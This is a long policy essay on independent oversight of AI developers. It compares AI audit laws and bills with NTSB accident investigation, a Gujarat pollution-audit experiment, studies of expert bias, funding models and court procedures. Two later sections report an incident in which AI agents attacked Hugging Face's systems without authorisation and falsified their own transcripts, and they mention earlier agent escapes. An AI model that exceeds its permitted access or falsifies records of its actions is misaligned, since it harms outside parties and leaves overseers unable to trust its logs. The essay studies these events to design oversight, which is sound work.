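The final law partly addresses her concern. It moved the start of the register from 2027 to 2029, and the state must set its criteria for IVOs under SB 813 a year before the register starts. But an ordinary registered auditor only has to follow industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". If none exist by 2029, buyers may mistake the state's published list of auditors for a list of good ones, despite the notice on the website.

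### The problem of lenient auditors

A developer that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one. It can ask several firms how they would interpret "substantially complied", hire the one with the loosest interpretation, and replace any firm that writes a harsh report. Auditors know this and may soften their reports to keep the work. The four texts vary a good deal in how strongly they guard against such leniency.

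Illinois relies mainly on auditors' independence and the publication of their reports. Readers can discount a thin report, and an audit firm that repeatedly approves bad practice may lose its reputation. But if redactions leave little detail in a report, readers cannot easily tell whether the company is safe or the auditor was lenient.

AB 1405 has the most detailed rules on personal conflicts of interest. An auditor cannot check its own work, and individuals cannot seek a job with the developer while auditing it. People who worked on the subject of the audit at the company cannot join the audit team for 12 months. These rules cover obvious conflicts but don't stop a firm with no such ties from being lenient to win next year's contract. The law leaves the report private, so there may be no public record of that leniency.

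The legislature also weakened one of the rules. Earlier drafts collected by CalMatters would have barred an auditor from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. The final version bans job-seeking only during the audit, so an auditor can apply to OpenAI the day after signing its report. A longer ban would have reduced the number of specialists willing to do audits, which matters in a field this small. Even so, a wait of a few months seems a small burden for removing an obvious temptation to please a future employer.

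SB 813 lets the state refuse or withdraw IVO status, including for conduct that casts doubt on an auditor's integrity. It bans payment that depends on the result, but not heavy reliance on one client. An earlier draft would have excluded auditors with any financial dependence on the developer. The final law excludes only those with operational or management dependence, though the state is to consider whether financial relationships affect an auditor's judgement. Developers can also hire an ordinary registered auditor instead of an IVO, or use no auditor at all.

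Early drafts of SB 813 show how rewarding developers for passing an audit could make the problem worse. One draft on CalMatters would have given developers a defence against lawsuits over injuries if a designated body had certified the model. A later draft replaced this with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Either version would have given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a lawsuit but does not decide it. This gives developers less reason to look for a lenient auditor, but also makes them less likely to seek an audit at all.

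The FRONTIER Act's rules for IVOs are the strongest of the four. An IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry as a whole, not just of one client. METR might have difficulty showing this even though it refuses payment, because it accepts free access and tokens from several companies. The Under Secretary could order a further assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, and would have to revoke the IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then failed to make. This exception gives IVOs a good reason to report problems.

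The threat works only if somebody discovers the failure. A model can be inadequately protected for years without harming anyone, and during that time a lenient IVO would look just like a competent one. The bill also weakens deterrence by protecting licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, except where wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organisations would risk a claim for billions of dollars. But this immunity also covers ordinary carelessness, so a victim could not sue an IVO for doing a poor job.

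Having someone other than the developer assign auditors would address the problem more directly, and a field experiment has tested this approach. None of the four texts adopts it for routine audits, although the Under Secretary's power to order extra assessments could be a step towards it.

### Where OpenAI, Anthropic and the sponsors stand

OpenAI and Anthropic have both supported outside assessment in general terms, for example by signing the White House Accord, and OpenAI has also called for compulsory government testing. In doing so, neither company endorsed any of the four texts. A company can sincerely want outside evaluators and still oppose a particular duty to give them its records.

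OpenAI prefers to settle scope and access before testing begins, which would fit poorly with the FRONTIER Act. Under the bill, an IVO could ask for whatever was reasonably necessary during the assessment, and the developer would have to comply even if it had not agreed to the request in advance.

Anthropic's proposal for evaluators with continuing, employee-like access is closer to the bill's ongoing assessments. But Accenture, Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, would have to show that it was independent of an industry whose products it promotes, and a strict regulator would be unlikely to agree that it was.

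The Illinois audit requirement passed the state's House 110–0, although Freeman Mathis & Gary reported that it remained contentious among some industry groups. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors have tried to limit industry opposition by covering few companies. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, co-sponsor Representative Scott Franklin said the act would apply to "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. This would spare smaller developers the cost but leave each IVO with very few possible clients. Losing one might take away a large part of an IVO's income, making it harder to be strict with any client that remains.

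## Accident investigators who can compel evidence: the US National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates American transport accidents, can issue subpoenas, which none of the private auditors in the American laws and bills can do. Its investigators can also enter the accident site, take away the wreckage and decide who tests it. But the board cannot fine a manufacturer for an unsafe product or ground an aircraft. Its five members, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent, decide the probable cause of an accident and recommend ways to prevent another. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), its investigations have no opposing sides and do not determine blame or legal liability.

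### What the board can demand

Before any investigator arrives, the aircraft's operator must start preserving the wreckage, the flight and voice recorders, maintenance records and internal memos about the accident. Until the board takes custody, people may move the wreckage only to rescue someone, protect the public or prevent further damage to it.

The board's investigators can inspect and copy any record related to an accident. Under the U.S. Code's *Inspections and autopsies*, the board alone decides how to test evidence, who does the testing and who watches. In May 2024 Congress also empowered the board to demand recordings from manufacturers and their suppliers, along with whatever it needs to read them and enough design data to run its own simulations. The nearest AI equivalent would be a demand for the agents' transcripts, the model's weights and the software needed to run it.

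Under the U.S. Code, the board enforces its subpoenas through the federal courts. Its own fines are small, with a maximum of $1,850 in 2022 for breaking certain aviation rules.

The interview rules are unusually helpful to investigators. A witness may bring one representative, who can be a lawyer, but the representative may not add to the testimony or argue for the witness's employer. An investigator can remove a representative who does either.

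Companies also have less control over publication than Anthropic had over METR's autumn report. A company can mark material as a trade secret and object to its release, but the board can publish it if a key finding, a recommendation or the probable cause depends on it. The company gets at least ten days' notice.

The board cannot enforce its recommendations. The Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), must answer each recommendation addressed to the Secretary within 90 days and may refuse it, but must give reasons. The board publishes both the recommendation and the answer. Manufacturers don't have to answer, so Boeing can ignore a recommendation and risk only bad publicity, unless the FAA turns it into a rule.

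### The door plug on Flight 1282

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as the plane climbed through 14,830 feet, about six minutes after leaving Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening that some airlines use for an extra exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely.

The NTSB opens an investigation of this kind by sending a team to the site, choosing which organisations will take part and dividing the work among specialist groups. Boeing signed its agreement to take part on 7 January. The missing door plug turned up in a Portland neighbourhood the same day, according to the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025).

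The table below draws mainly on the final report, the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025).

| Evidence | Power or duty that applied | What it yielded |
|---|---|---|
| The plug and its fittings | Custody of wreckage and sole control of testing | Four bolts were missing before the flight, and the plug had crept upwards on earlier flights |
| Factory records | Boeing's cooperation, with inspection powers and subpoenas in reserve | Workers opened the plug on 18 September 2023 for rivet repairs and closed it the next day, but nobody wrote the required removal record |
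| A photograph from Boeing | The same | The plug closed, with its hardware missing |
| Boeing's workers | Interviews, and a hearing with subpoenaed witnesses | Nobody said they knew who had opened the plug |
| The cockpit voice recorder | The operator's duty to preserve recordings | No audio of the accident, because the recorder kept only two hours and had recorded over it |

The physical evidence showed what had failed. The factory's paperwork was much less help, because nobody had written the record investigators needed and a subpoena could not produce it. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the board, told senators in March 2024 that the factory's security cameras had also recorded over the relevant footage.

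That June, a Boeing executive gave journalists unpublished details of the investigation and speculated about the cause. The NTSB (2024) wrote to Boeing's chief executive that some of these statements were either inaccurate or unknown to investigators. The letter was the board's second warning to the company that year. The board stopped giving Boeing the information it was gathering, and it subpoenaed company witnesses for a hearing in August. It also barred Boeing from questioning other participants at the hearing, though Boeing still had to cooperate.

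An AI company can cut off METR's access, but here the board cut off Boeing's and could still demand Boeing's records.

At a public meeting on 24 June 2025, the board found that the probable cause of the accident was Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. Boeing's instructions for removing parts had caused compliance problems for at least ten years, and the FAA had accepted fixes that did not work. The board made 11 new recommendations to the FAA and eight to Boeing.

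Michigan Public (2025) reported that investigators still didn't know who had put the plug back and had never found the bolts. The worker's name mattered much less to the board than it might have to a prosecutor or a plaintiff. Opening a plug was an unusual job, nobody experienced in it was on duty, and Boeing's training and instructions would probably have been inadequate for another worker too.

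The missing cockpit audio shows what can happen when nobody has to follow the board's recommendations. The board had already urged the FAA to require recorders that keep 25 hours of sound, and it repeated the recommendation in this report. It also listed the investigations since October 2018 that were hampered because a recorder had overwritten its audio.

### Manufacturers inside the investigation

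The NTSB has about 400 employees and investigates about 2,500 accidents and incidents a year, according to the NTSB's *The Party System*. It does this partly by borrowing technical staff from "parties", organisations whose employees, activities or products were involved. The FAA has a right to take part, while the board chooses the other parties, and nobody can appeal against its choice.

Parties cannot send lawyers, or anyone representing insurers or people claiming compensation. Where possible, they must leave out staff who were directly involved in the accident. An injured passenger therefore cannot send an expert to help examine a door plug, although Boeing can send an engineer.

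Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than almost anyone, but Boeing stands to lose a great deal if the board faults it. The board handles this conflict of interest by dividing the work into stages. Parties such as Boeing help gather the facts and check the factual reports for accuracy. The board's staff then do the analysis without them, though each party can propose findings, which go into a public file.

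This doesn't remove the conflict, because the analysis depends on which facts the investigators gathered. A party that knows of records that reflect badly on it can fail to mention them. The Code of Federal Regulations lets the board expel a party for withholding information, but the board has to discover the omission first.

Parties also gain an advantage in any later lawsuit, because a manufacturer can start thinking about its defence while passengers are still waiting for the public file. The NTSB makes party representatives certify that they are not there to prepare for litigation, but the same form includes an acknowledgement that facts they learn may eventually be used in a lawsuit.

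In return, a party to the investigation must tell the board if it reviews its own procedures because of the accident, and must hand over the findings. Under a similar agreement, OpenAI would have had to show METR and Redwood its own report before publishing it.

### Keeping the report out of damages suits

Under the U.S. Code, no part of a board report on an accident can be used in a civil action for damages arising from that accident. A federal court applied this rule in a helicopter case, striking out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*.

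The rule may encourage engineers to be candid about their mistakes because a jury will not read the board's report. The company also has less reason to dispute the report's wording, and the board can criticise a bad procedure without in effect deciding who pays compensation. The METR and Redwood investigators, who worried that a harsh report would discourage future invitations, had no such protection.

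The protection covers only the board's conclusions, not the underlying facts. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2010) distinguishes the board's report from the investigator's factual report. A plaintiff's expert can often use the facts to reach the same conclusion as the board. The bar also refers only to suits for damages, so it does not promise immunity from prosecution. The board passed details of Boeing's press briefing to the Justice Department, which was already investigating the company.

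Cockpit recordings have stronger protection. A judge must examine a recording privately and can release it to the parties only if one of them could not otherwise get a fair trial. Even then, the court must restrict its use to that case. An AI statute could protect candid interviews similarly and leave transcripts of what the agents did available as ordinary evidence.

Flight 1282 gives only weak evidence for the candour argument. Boeing's workers spoke to investigators who were not looking for someone to punish, but nobody identified the person who opened the plug. Perhaps none of them knew, or they may have feared their employer, from whom the rule does not protect them.

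For AI, the wording of such a bar would matter a great deal. California's lawsuit against OpenAI seeks civil penalties and changes to how the company tests its models. A bar that covers only suits for "damages" might not stop a state from using a safety report in a case like that, and companies would notice the gap.

### Proposals for AI

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, METR called on AI companies to log cases of agent misbehaviour and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. According to The Decoder, investigators would try to explain both what the agents did and where the behaviour came from. They might trace it to training runs that had rewarded it, then judge whether the company's planned fix would remove the cause.

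METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. A more thorough inquiry could include ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data, retrain the model and check whether the behaviour changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and narrower inquiries to supply basic facts sooner. The NTSB works in a similar way. It published a preliminary report on Flight 1282 in February 2024, about a month after the accident, and finished its investigation 16 months later.

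METR addressed its proposal to companies, which could refuse. The policy writer Anton Leicht wants the US government to secure access for outside evaluators, both to investigate incidents and to monitor the companies continuously. He would prefer a statute but doubts that Congress will act in time. As a stopgap, he proposes that a White House official telephone the company and tell it to let the evaluators in.

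Leicht prefers private evaluators to federal investigators. He thinks that the government lacks the expertise, that any agency given the job could lose it in a fight between departments, and that company staff would stop talking if officials joined their conversations. He also considers it too intrusive to place officials inside private companies. He accepts that evaluators may grow too close to the companies that host them, but thinks they could be tougher if the government, rather than the company, decided to send them.

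That last argument is persuasive, but a telephone call, unlike a statute, can't give an evaluator subpoena power or protect witnesses. It also leaves the decision to investigate with officials who may have political reasons to avoid an investigation. The NTSB, by contrast, has to investigate civil aviation accidents whether or not the White House is interested.

In 2022 the Biden administration set up a similar board for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, with members from government and industry but no subpoena power. The board relied on voluntary cooperation, yet its 2024 report on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service harshly criticized Microsoft. But the board existed only by executive order, and in January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating another Chinese hacking campaign.

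### Where the comparison with aviation holds

AI companies could preserve evidence better than airlines can. A company can give exact copies of a transcript to several teams, and if it keeps the model and the test environment, investigators can try to reproduce the behaviour, whereas nobody can rerun an air accident. But the company has to save all this before it knows that anything has gone wrong, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack had learned to falsify their own transcripts. An AI board would need something like a flight recorder, a compulsory log that the agents cannot edit, kept for much longer than two hours.

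A greater weakness of the analogy is that an AI incident can be hard to notice, even for the company responsible, whereas a hole in an airliner is obvious to everyone on board. OpenAI's agents took about 17,600 automated actions against Hugging Face over two and a half days. OpenAI didn't realise that its own models were responsible until at least a week after the first misbehaviour, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's systems, no outsider could have reported it.

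An AI board would therefore depend on companies to search for incidents and report them. Aviation has some of this problem too. The plane flew with the unsecured plug for about three months, and a routine preflight inspection could not have revealed that the plug was moving.

The call to the FBI also raises the question of who would control the evidence. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority*, the NTSB gives up its priority over other investigators if an accident may have been an intentional crime, though it can continue its own inquiry. A break-in by AI agents looks like a crime until someone finds out that no human ordered it. Unless the law prevents it, prosecutors could control the evidence during the weeks when safety investigators most need it.

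The NTSB's statute lets it hire outside experts and contract with non-profits for studies. An AI board could share scarce expertise by hiring METR or Redwood on similar terms. Their investigators could then rely on the board's legal powers and wouldn't need the company's invitation.

The party system would be harder to copy. After an aviation accident, the airline, the manufacturer and its suppliers often have reasons to correct one another's accounts. OpenAI built the agents, designed their test environment and kept the records, so no comparable party could have contradicted its account. Hugging Face could have contributed evidence from its own servers but knew nothing about how OpenAI had trained the agents.

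An AI board also can't expect to explain a model's behaviour as confidently as engineers explain a missing bolt. It might do better with questions about the organisation. The NTSB relied more on records and interviews than on aeronautical science when it traced Flight 1282's failure to poor training, confusing instructions and warnings that went unheeded for a decade. An AI board could ask who approved a test and what managers had been told about earlier escapes before researchers work out why the agents behaved as they did.

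## What changes when the audited company does not choose or pay the auditor

AI companies usually choose their outside evaluators, and some also pay them, whereas Boeing could not choose the NTSB's investigators and did not pay them. The AI cases can't show how much this affects what evaluators report, because nobody knows what another evaluator would have reported about the same company. Factory pollution is easier to study because a second team can measure it again.

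### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Heavily polluting plants there had needed a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

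The system had safeguards on paper, as the American laws on AI auditors do. An auditing firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, its teams had to requalify every two years, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor that filed false reports. But an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800) to carry out, while plants in the ordinary system paid an average of 24,000, so some auditors were probably making up readings without taking samples.

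The sample was all 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that needed this kind of audit. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a reformed system and left 240 in the ordinary one. The reform had four parts:

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor at random for each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. **Payment from a central pool.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
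3. **Repeat measurements.** Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to take a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
4. **Pay for accuracy, from the second year.** The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements got 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

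Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants in the ordinary system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, and that 73% of plants were in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 59% of plants over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

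In the reformed system, false reports of compliance were about 80% less common, at roughly 5% of readings. Some auditing firms worked in both systems at once and reported more truthfully in the reformed one, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest firms. Some false reporting probably continued, since auditors still reported 39% of particle readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' measurements.

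About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with reformed audits than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator behaved, since it rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for a small violation but did so more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit.

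The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reporting because it depends partly on a few ordinary plants with extremely high readings. Capping those readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the readings were genuine. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth about $7,300.

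### Why the four parts are hard to separate

Every reformed plant got all the reforms at once, so the experiment measures their combined effect. The researchers had too few plants to test each reform separately, and they argue that some would fail alone. An auditor who is paid more but whose work isn't checked can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when someone checks the readings. If auditors are assigned at random but the fee is too low, they can't afford to do the sampling.

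Two findings bear on the separate effects of the reform's parts. When pay for accuracy began, the pollution auditors reported at reformed plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, interrupting a downward trend. Audit firms that had recently had a reading checked also reported more accurately on plants in the ordinary system. But the researchers did not randomly vary either condition on its own, so this evidence is only suggestive. They have no comparable evidence for random assignment, the part closest to what AI reformers propose. The results therefore don't justify expecting the 80% reduction from a scheme that assigns evaluators but never checks their work.

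### When a lenient report pays

Suppose an AI evaluator makes a profit of $100,000 a year from auditing one developer, and this year it finds a serious problem. The developer will keep the evaluator for five more years if it plays the problem down, but will hire someone else if it writes a harsh report. The evaluator would therefore make $500,000 more in future profit by being lenient.

If somebody exposed the lenient report, the evaluator would lose $2 million in penalties and other business, but there is only a 5% chance of that. The expected cost is 5% of $2 million, or $100,000, so on average the evaluator gains $400,000 by being lenient. In general, leniency pays when

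*F* > *p* × *L*

where *F* is the future profit that depends on a lenient report, *p* is the chance of exposure and *L* is the loss if it happens. With these figures, the chance of exposure would have to be above 25% before honesty paid better.

Suppose an outside body assigns evaluators and pays them a fixed fee. The evaluator's future work no longer depends on pleasing this developer, so *F* falls to zero and even a 5% chance of exposure deters a lenient audit. But the developer could still offer a consulting contract worth $300,000 in profit, more than the $100,000 expected cost of exposure. If a second team rechecks a random fifth of all audits and always recognises a lenient one, the expected cost rises to at least $400,000 and the contract is no longer worth taking.

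Rechecks also deter an evaluator from taking the fee and doing hardly any testing. The loss *L* may be smaller in AI than in other industries, because an evaluator with only one or two clients has little other business to lose.

### Experts who favour the side that hired them

This calculation assumes that the auditor knows the report is lenient. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) tested whether experts favour their employer even when nobody rewards them for it. The researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess offenders from case files and deceived them about who had requested the assessments.

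Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the experts had received free training and thought they were working on a real legal case. A retired lawyer spoke to them for about 15 minutes, telling half that he represented the prosecution and the other half that he represented the defence. All the experts then scored the same three main files for $100 each. Only four guessed that it was an experiment.

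The experts used two common tests. In the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, a clinician scores an offender's psychopathic traits out of 40. The Static-99 estimates the risk of reoffending and leaves less room for judgement. On the checklist, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average. The largest effect in the experiment was a gap of 0.85 standard deviations between the two groups' averages.

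The researchers also compared each prosecution expert with each defence expert, as if the two had met in court. In 29% of these pairs, the prosecution expert's checklist score was more than six points higher. Normal variation would produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs. Scores on the Static-99 showed a similar but smaller bias.

Most of these experts were probably not lying. They earned the same fee whatever score they gave, though some may have hoped for more work. When the researchers later showed them the results, the experts tended to think other people were the ones at risk of bias. Public employees blamed private practitioners, for example, and older experts blamed younger ones. But the researchers could not observe anyone's intentions, and because no group worked for a neutral party, they could not tell which side's scores were further from the truth. UVA Health, part of the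 university where Murrie worked, also noted that not every expert showed the bias.

Later results are mixed. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to judge whether an allegation of child abuse was credible. Participants' overall ratings did not differ significantly according to who had hired them, but those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the allegation. Asking participants to compare the competing explanations in a structured table did not reduce this bias. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which letters from opposing parties failed to produce the bias. The effect is therefore real in some settings, but it may not be as large as 0.85 for every hired expert.

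If AI evaluators behave similarly, the bias would probably be smaller in an automated test score than in a judgement about whether a company's safeguards are adequate. A promise to be objective would not remove it, since the experts Murrie studied generally thought they were already objective. A repeat assessment by a team not allied with any side could help, because it can reveal a bias whether or not the first evaluator is aware of it.

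Evaluators may also decide which side they will work for before anyone hires them. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death penalty cases. About 9% would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and none would do the reverse. Those 9% were especially opposed to the death penalty. Randomly assigning AI evaluators would stop a company from picking its favourite, but if people who distrust the companies refuse to do such work, the remaining evaluators may all be sympathetic to the companies.

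### Four ways to fund AI evaluators

Direct fees, such as Anthropic's payments to Accenture, most resemble Gujarat's ordinary system. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes the same weakness in credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could try another agency if the first didn't give them the top rating. Disclosing such fees helps readers judge a report, but the evaluator still has the same reason to be lenient.

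When philanthropy funds an evaluator such as METR, the company pays no fee, but the evaluator still needs the company's invitation. That need can influence the evaluator much as the future profit in the example does. Donors can also be biased. An evaluator funded by a donor because the donor thinks AI is dangerous may feel that it should support that view. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) adds that philanthropic money is too unpredictable and scarce to support the whole field.

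They propose a pooled industry fund instead. Each leading AI company would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at the spending levels they used. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would move to a different company after a set period.

A voluntary fund is weak because companies can leave it. A company that dislikes its assessor could threaten to stop contributing, which would put pressure on the fund's managers even though the assessor's fee was safe. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about online content, has a similar problem. Meta cannot take back the $130 million it put into a trust for the board, but the board still relies on Meta to add more.

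A compulsory levy would remove this threat. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes a law requiring companies to pay into a fund run by an administrator that neither the companies nor the evaluators control. Evaluators would bid for each job, and an independent committee would oversee the choice. A company could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but could not choose a replacement. Some of the paper's authors work for evaluation organisations, which could earn money from such a fund.

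| | Direct fees | Philanthropy | Voluntary fund (Koivula and Tlaie) | Compulsory levy (*Key Institutional Considerations*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The company | The company and the evaluator agree | The fund | The fund's administrator |
| Who pays? | The company | Donors | AI companies jointly | AI companies, by law |
| How could the company retaliate? | Hire someone else | Withdraw access | Leave the fund | Lobby to change the law |
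| Who pays for repeat assessments? | Nobody, as a rule | Nobody, as a rule | Not specified | A protected reserve |
| Does accuracy affect pay? | No | No | Not specified | Indirectly, because reviews of past work affect future assignments |

The levy includes more of the Gujarat reform than the other three models do, but it would choose evaluators by merit or rotation instead of a random draw. This suits specialised work better but gives companies more to lobby about. The Gujarat pool also held money raised for the study, so nobody has tested a pool funded by the audited industry.

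A government that controls the levy could also interfere, as the White House did with CAISI's publications. The paper therefore suggests protecting the body that approves evaluators from political changes and having a separately governed administrator hand out the money.

American accounting offers only a partial precedent. Public companies pay a compulsory fee that supports the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, but the board supervises auditors, and each company still hires its own auditor. Britain's financial regulator comes closer because it can appoint an outside expert to review a firm and make the firm pay. An AI regulator could adopt the same power without first setting up a fund.

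No funding model removes every financial tie. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on the most capable AI systems own shares in the companies that build them. Such an expert would have a reason to protect the industry even if a fund assigned the work at random, so the fund would also need rules about shareholdings.

### Why AI assessments are harder to repeat

The colleges in Gujarat could check an auditor by taking another sample at the same spot with the same method and comparing the results. They had plenty of practice at this and never audited these plants themselves. An AI assessment may take months, and few people outside the companies could repeat it. A second team would also need the same model, tools and internal records from the company, which would expose its secrets to more people.

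The comparison would also be harder to interpret. If one team finds that a model can help with a cyberattack and another does not, the second team may have been lenient, or it may have prompted the model less skilfully. If evaluators' pay depended on agreeing with a second team, they might report whatever they expected that team to say. Pay for accuracy should therefore wait until evaluators can reliably measure what they are testing for.

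A cheaper check would be to save an evaluator's test transcripts and give a random sample to another team without revealing the original conclusions. This would work much like giving Murrie's experts the same files, and could show whether the first team had interpreted its evidence too kindly. The second team would still have to run new tests to find out whether the first had tried hard enough to bring out a dangerous capability, and search for records itself to find out whether the company had withheld any.

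Random assignment also works better when many auditors can do the same job. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms in the experiment's first year, and any of them could sample a textile plant's wastewater. In AI, a random draw might send biologists to assess a company's computer security. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn about a client. AI evaluators need that time, but months inside one company may make them more sympathetic to it than an auditor who visits for three days a year would be.

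Gujarat's auditors may also have been unusually dishonest before the reform. METR has published criticism of companies that gave it access, which few of those auditors would have done, so a similar reform might improve AI evaluations less. In Gujarat, the dirtiest plants had a reason to clean up because the regulator could cut off their electricity. An accurate AI evaluation would give a company much less reason to change if no regulator could act on it.

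## How adversarial and inquisitorial courts find facts

The forensic experts who favoured whichever side had hired them work in an adversarial system, where the opposing parties normally gather and present the evidence and a judge or jury decides between them. In an inquisitorial system, a judge or other official directs the search for evidence on both sides. The United States and Britain mostly use adversarial procedures, while Germany and France mostly use inquisitorial ones. Lawyers do not agree precisely on what either term covers, according to the encyclopedia entry *Adversary System*, but Americans usually associate the adversarial kind with a fairly passive judge and jury and with lawyers who cross-examine witnesses.

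### One faulty machine in two courts

Suppose a drinks company buys a bottling machine for $600,000. Four months later a valve fails and production stops for weeks. The buyer says the valve was badly designed, and the maker says the buyer neglected the maintenance. Each has a document it would rather not show. The maker has a memo in which one of its engineers warned that the valve wears out early. The buyer has a maintenance log with two missed services. Neither side knows about the other's document.

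In an American federal court, the buyer starts with a complaint, which can be fairly short. Most of the fact-finding happens next, in discovery. The buyer's lawyers can ask for all documents about failures of this valve without knowing whether any exist. The request must be relevant and proportionate to what is at stake, and the maker can withhold confidential communications with its lawyers. Otherwise the maker must search its own files and hand over the memo, however damaging it is. The maker's lawyers can get the maintenance log in the same way.

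Each side can also take up to ten depositions, which are pretrial interviews under oath, each normally lasting no more than a day. The buyer can therefore question the engineer who wrote the memo. Its lawyers can also subpoena outsiders, such as the company that supplied the valve. If the maker hides the memo and the judge finds out, the judge can make it pay costs, treat the design fault as proved or, if the concealment is bad enough, decide the case against it.

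Each side hires its own engineer as an expert. The judge can exclude an expert whose methods are unreliable. American judges can also appoint a neutral expert but rarely do. The judge sets a deadline for discovery, and until then the lawyers decide what to look for and when to stop. If the case goes to trial, a jury usually hears all the evidence in one continuous session and decides whether a design fault was more likely than not.

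A German civil court starts with much fuller paperwork. The buyer has to set out its facts in detail and name the evidence for each one. The judge reads what both sides have sent, tells the lawyers which points seem important or poorly supported, and then decides what evidence the court will hear. There is no sharp division between preparation and trial. If the judge thinks the missed services could settle the case, the court can take up maintenance first and may never consider the valve's design.

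The judge also questions the witnesses, first asking them to tell the story in their own words. The lawyers can add questions but usually ask few, partly because the judge has already covered the main points and partly because a long list would suggest that the judge had done the job badly. The judge appoints one engineer, often from a list of publicly certified experts, to answer the technical question. If the parties agree on a person, the judge has to accept their choice. Either party can object that an expert is biased, and can question the expert in court. The loser normally pays for the expert, the court and both sides' lawyers.

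The judge decides when the court has enough evidence. The standard of proof is higher than in the American case, because a German judge must be personally convinced that an account is true, not just find it more likely than the other. If the evidence makes a design fault about 60% likely, the buyer should win in the United States and lose in Germany.

### Why the German judge may see fewer documents

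The German judge may never see the engineer's memo. A judge can order the maker to produce a document, but generally only one that a party has referred to, and the buyer doesn't know the memo exists. A request for all documents about the valve would probably fail, because German courts do not let a party demand an opponent's files in the hope of finding grounds for a case. The buyer's best chance of learning about the memo is for a witness to mention it.

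The penalties are weaker too. A judge can fine an outsider who refuses to produce a document without a good reason. If the maker ignores an order, the judge can hold the refusal against it when weighing the evidence but cannot fine it or send anyone to jail.

Although the judge directs the search for facts in a German civil case, the parties decide what the dispute is about. The judge must accept facts that both sides agree on and cannot base a judgment on facts that neither has raised. The judge also has other cases and no investigators. The American buyer, by contrast, has lawyers whose job is to find damaging documents, a right to ask for them in general terms, and an opponent who faces serious penalties for hiding them.

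German law makes up for some of this by adjusting what each side has to explain. When only the maker could know how it tested the valve, the court may require it to describe the tests instead of just denying the fault. If the maker gives no proper answer, the court can accept the buyer's version. The buyer can then win without the memo, but must first know enough about the valve to make a specific accusation.

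American discovery produces more evidence, but it is expensive. If the maker has to review 200,000 emails at $1 each to find the 300 that matter, the search costs a third of the price of the machine. The maker normally pays, so the buyer has little reason to keep its request small, and the maker may settle a weak claim to avoid the bill. A judge can narrow the request or shift some of the cost to the buyer, but must decide without seeing the emails.

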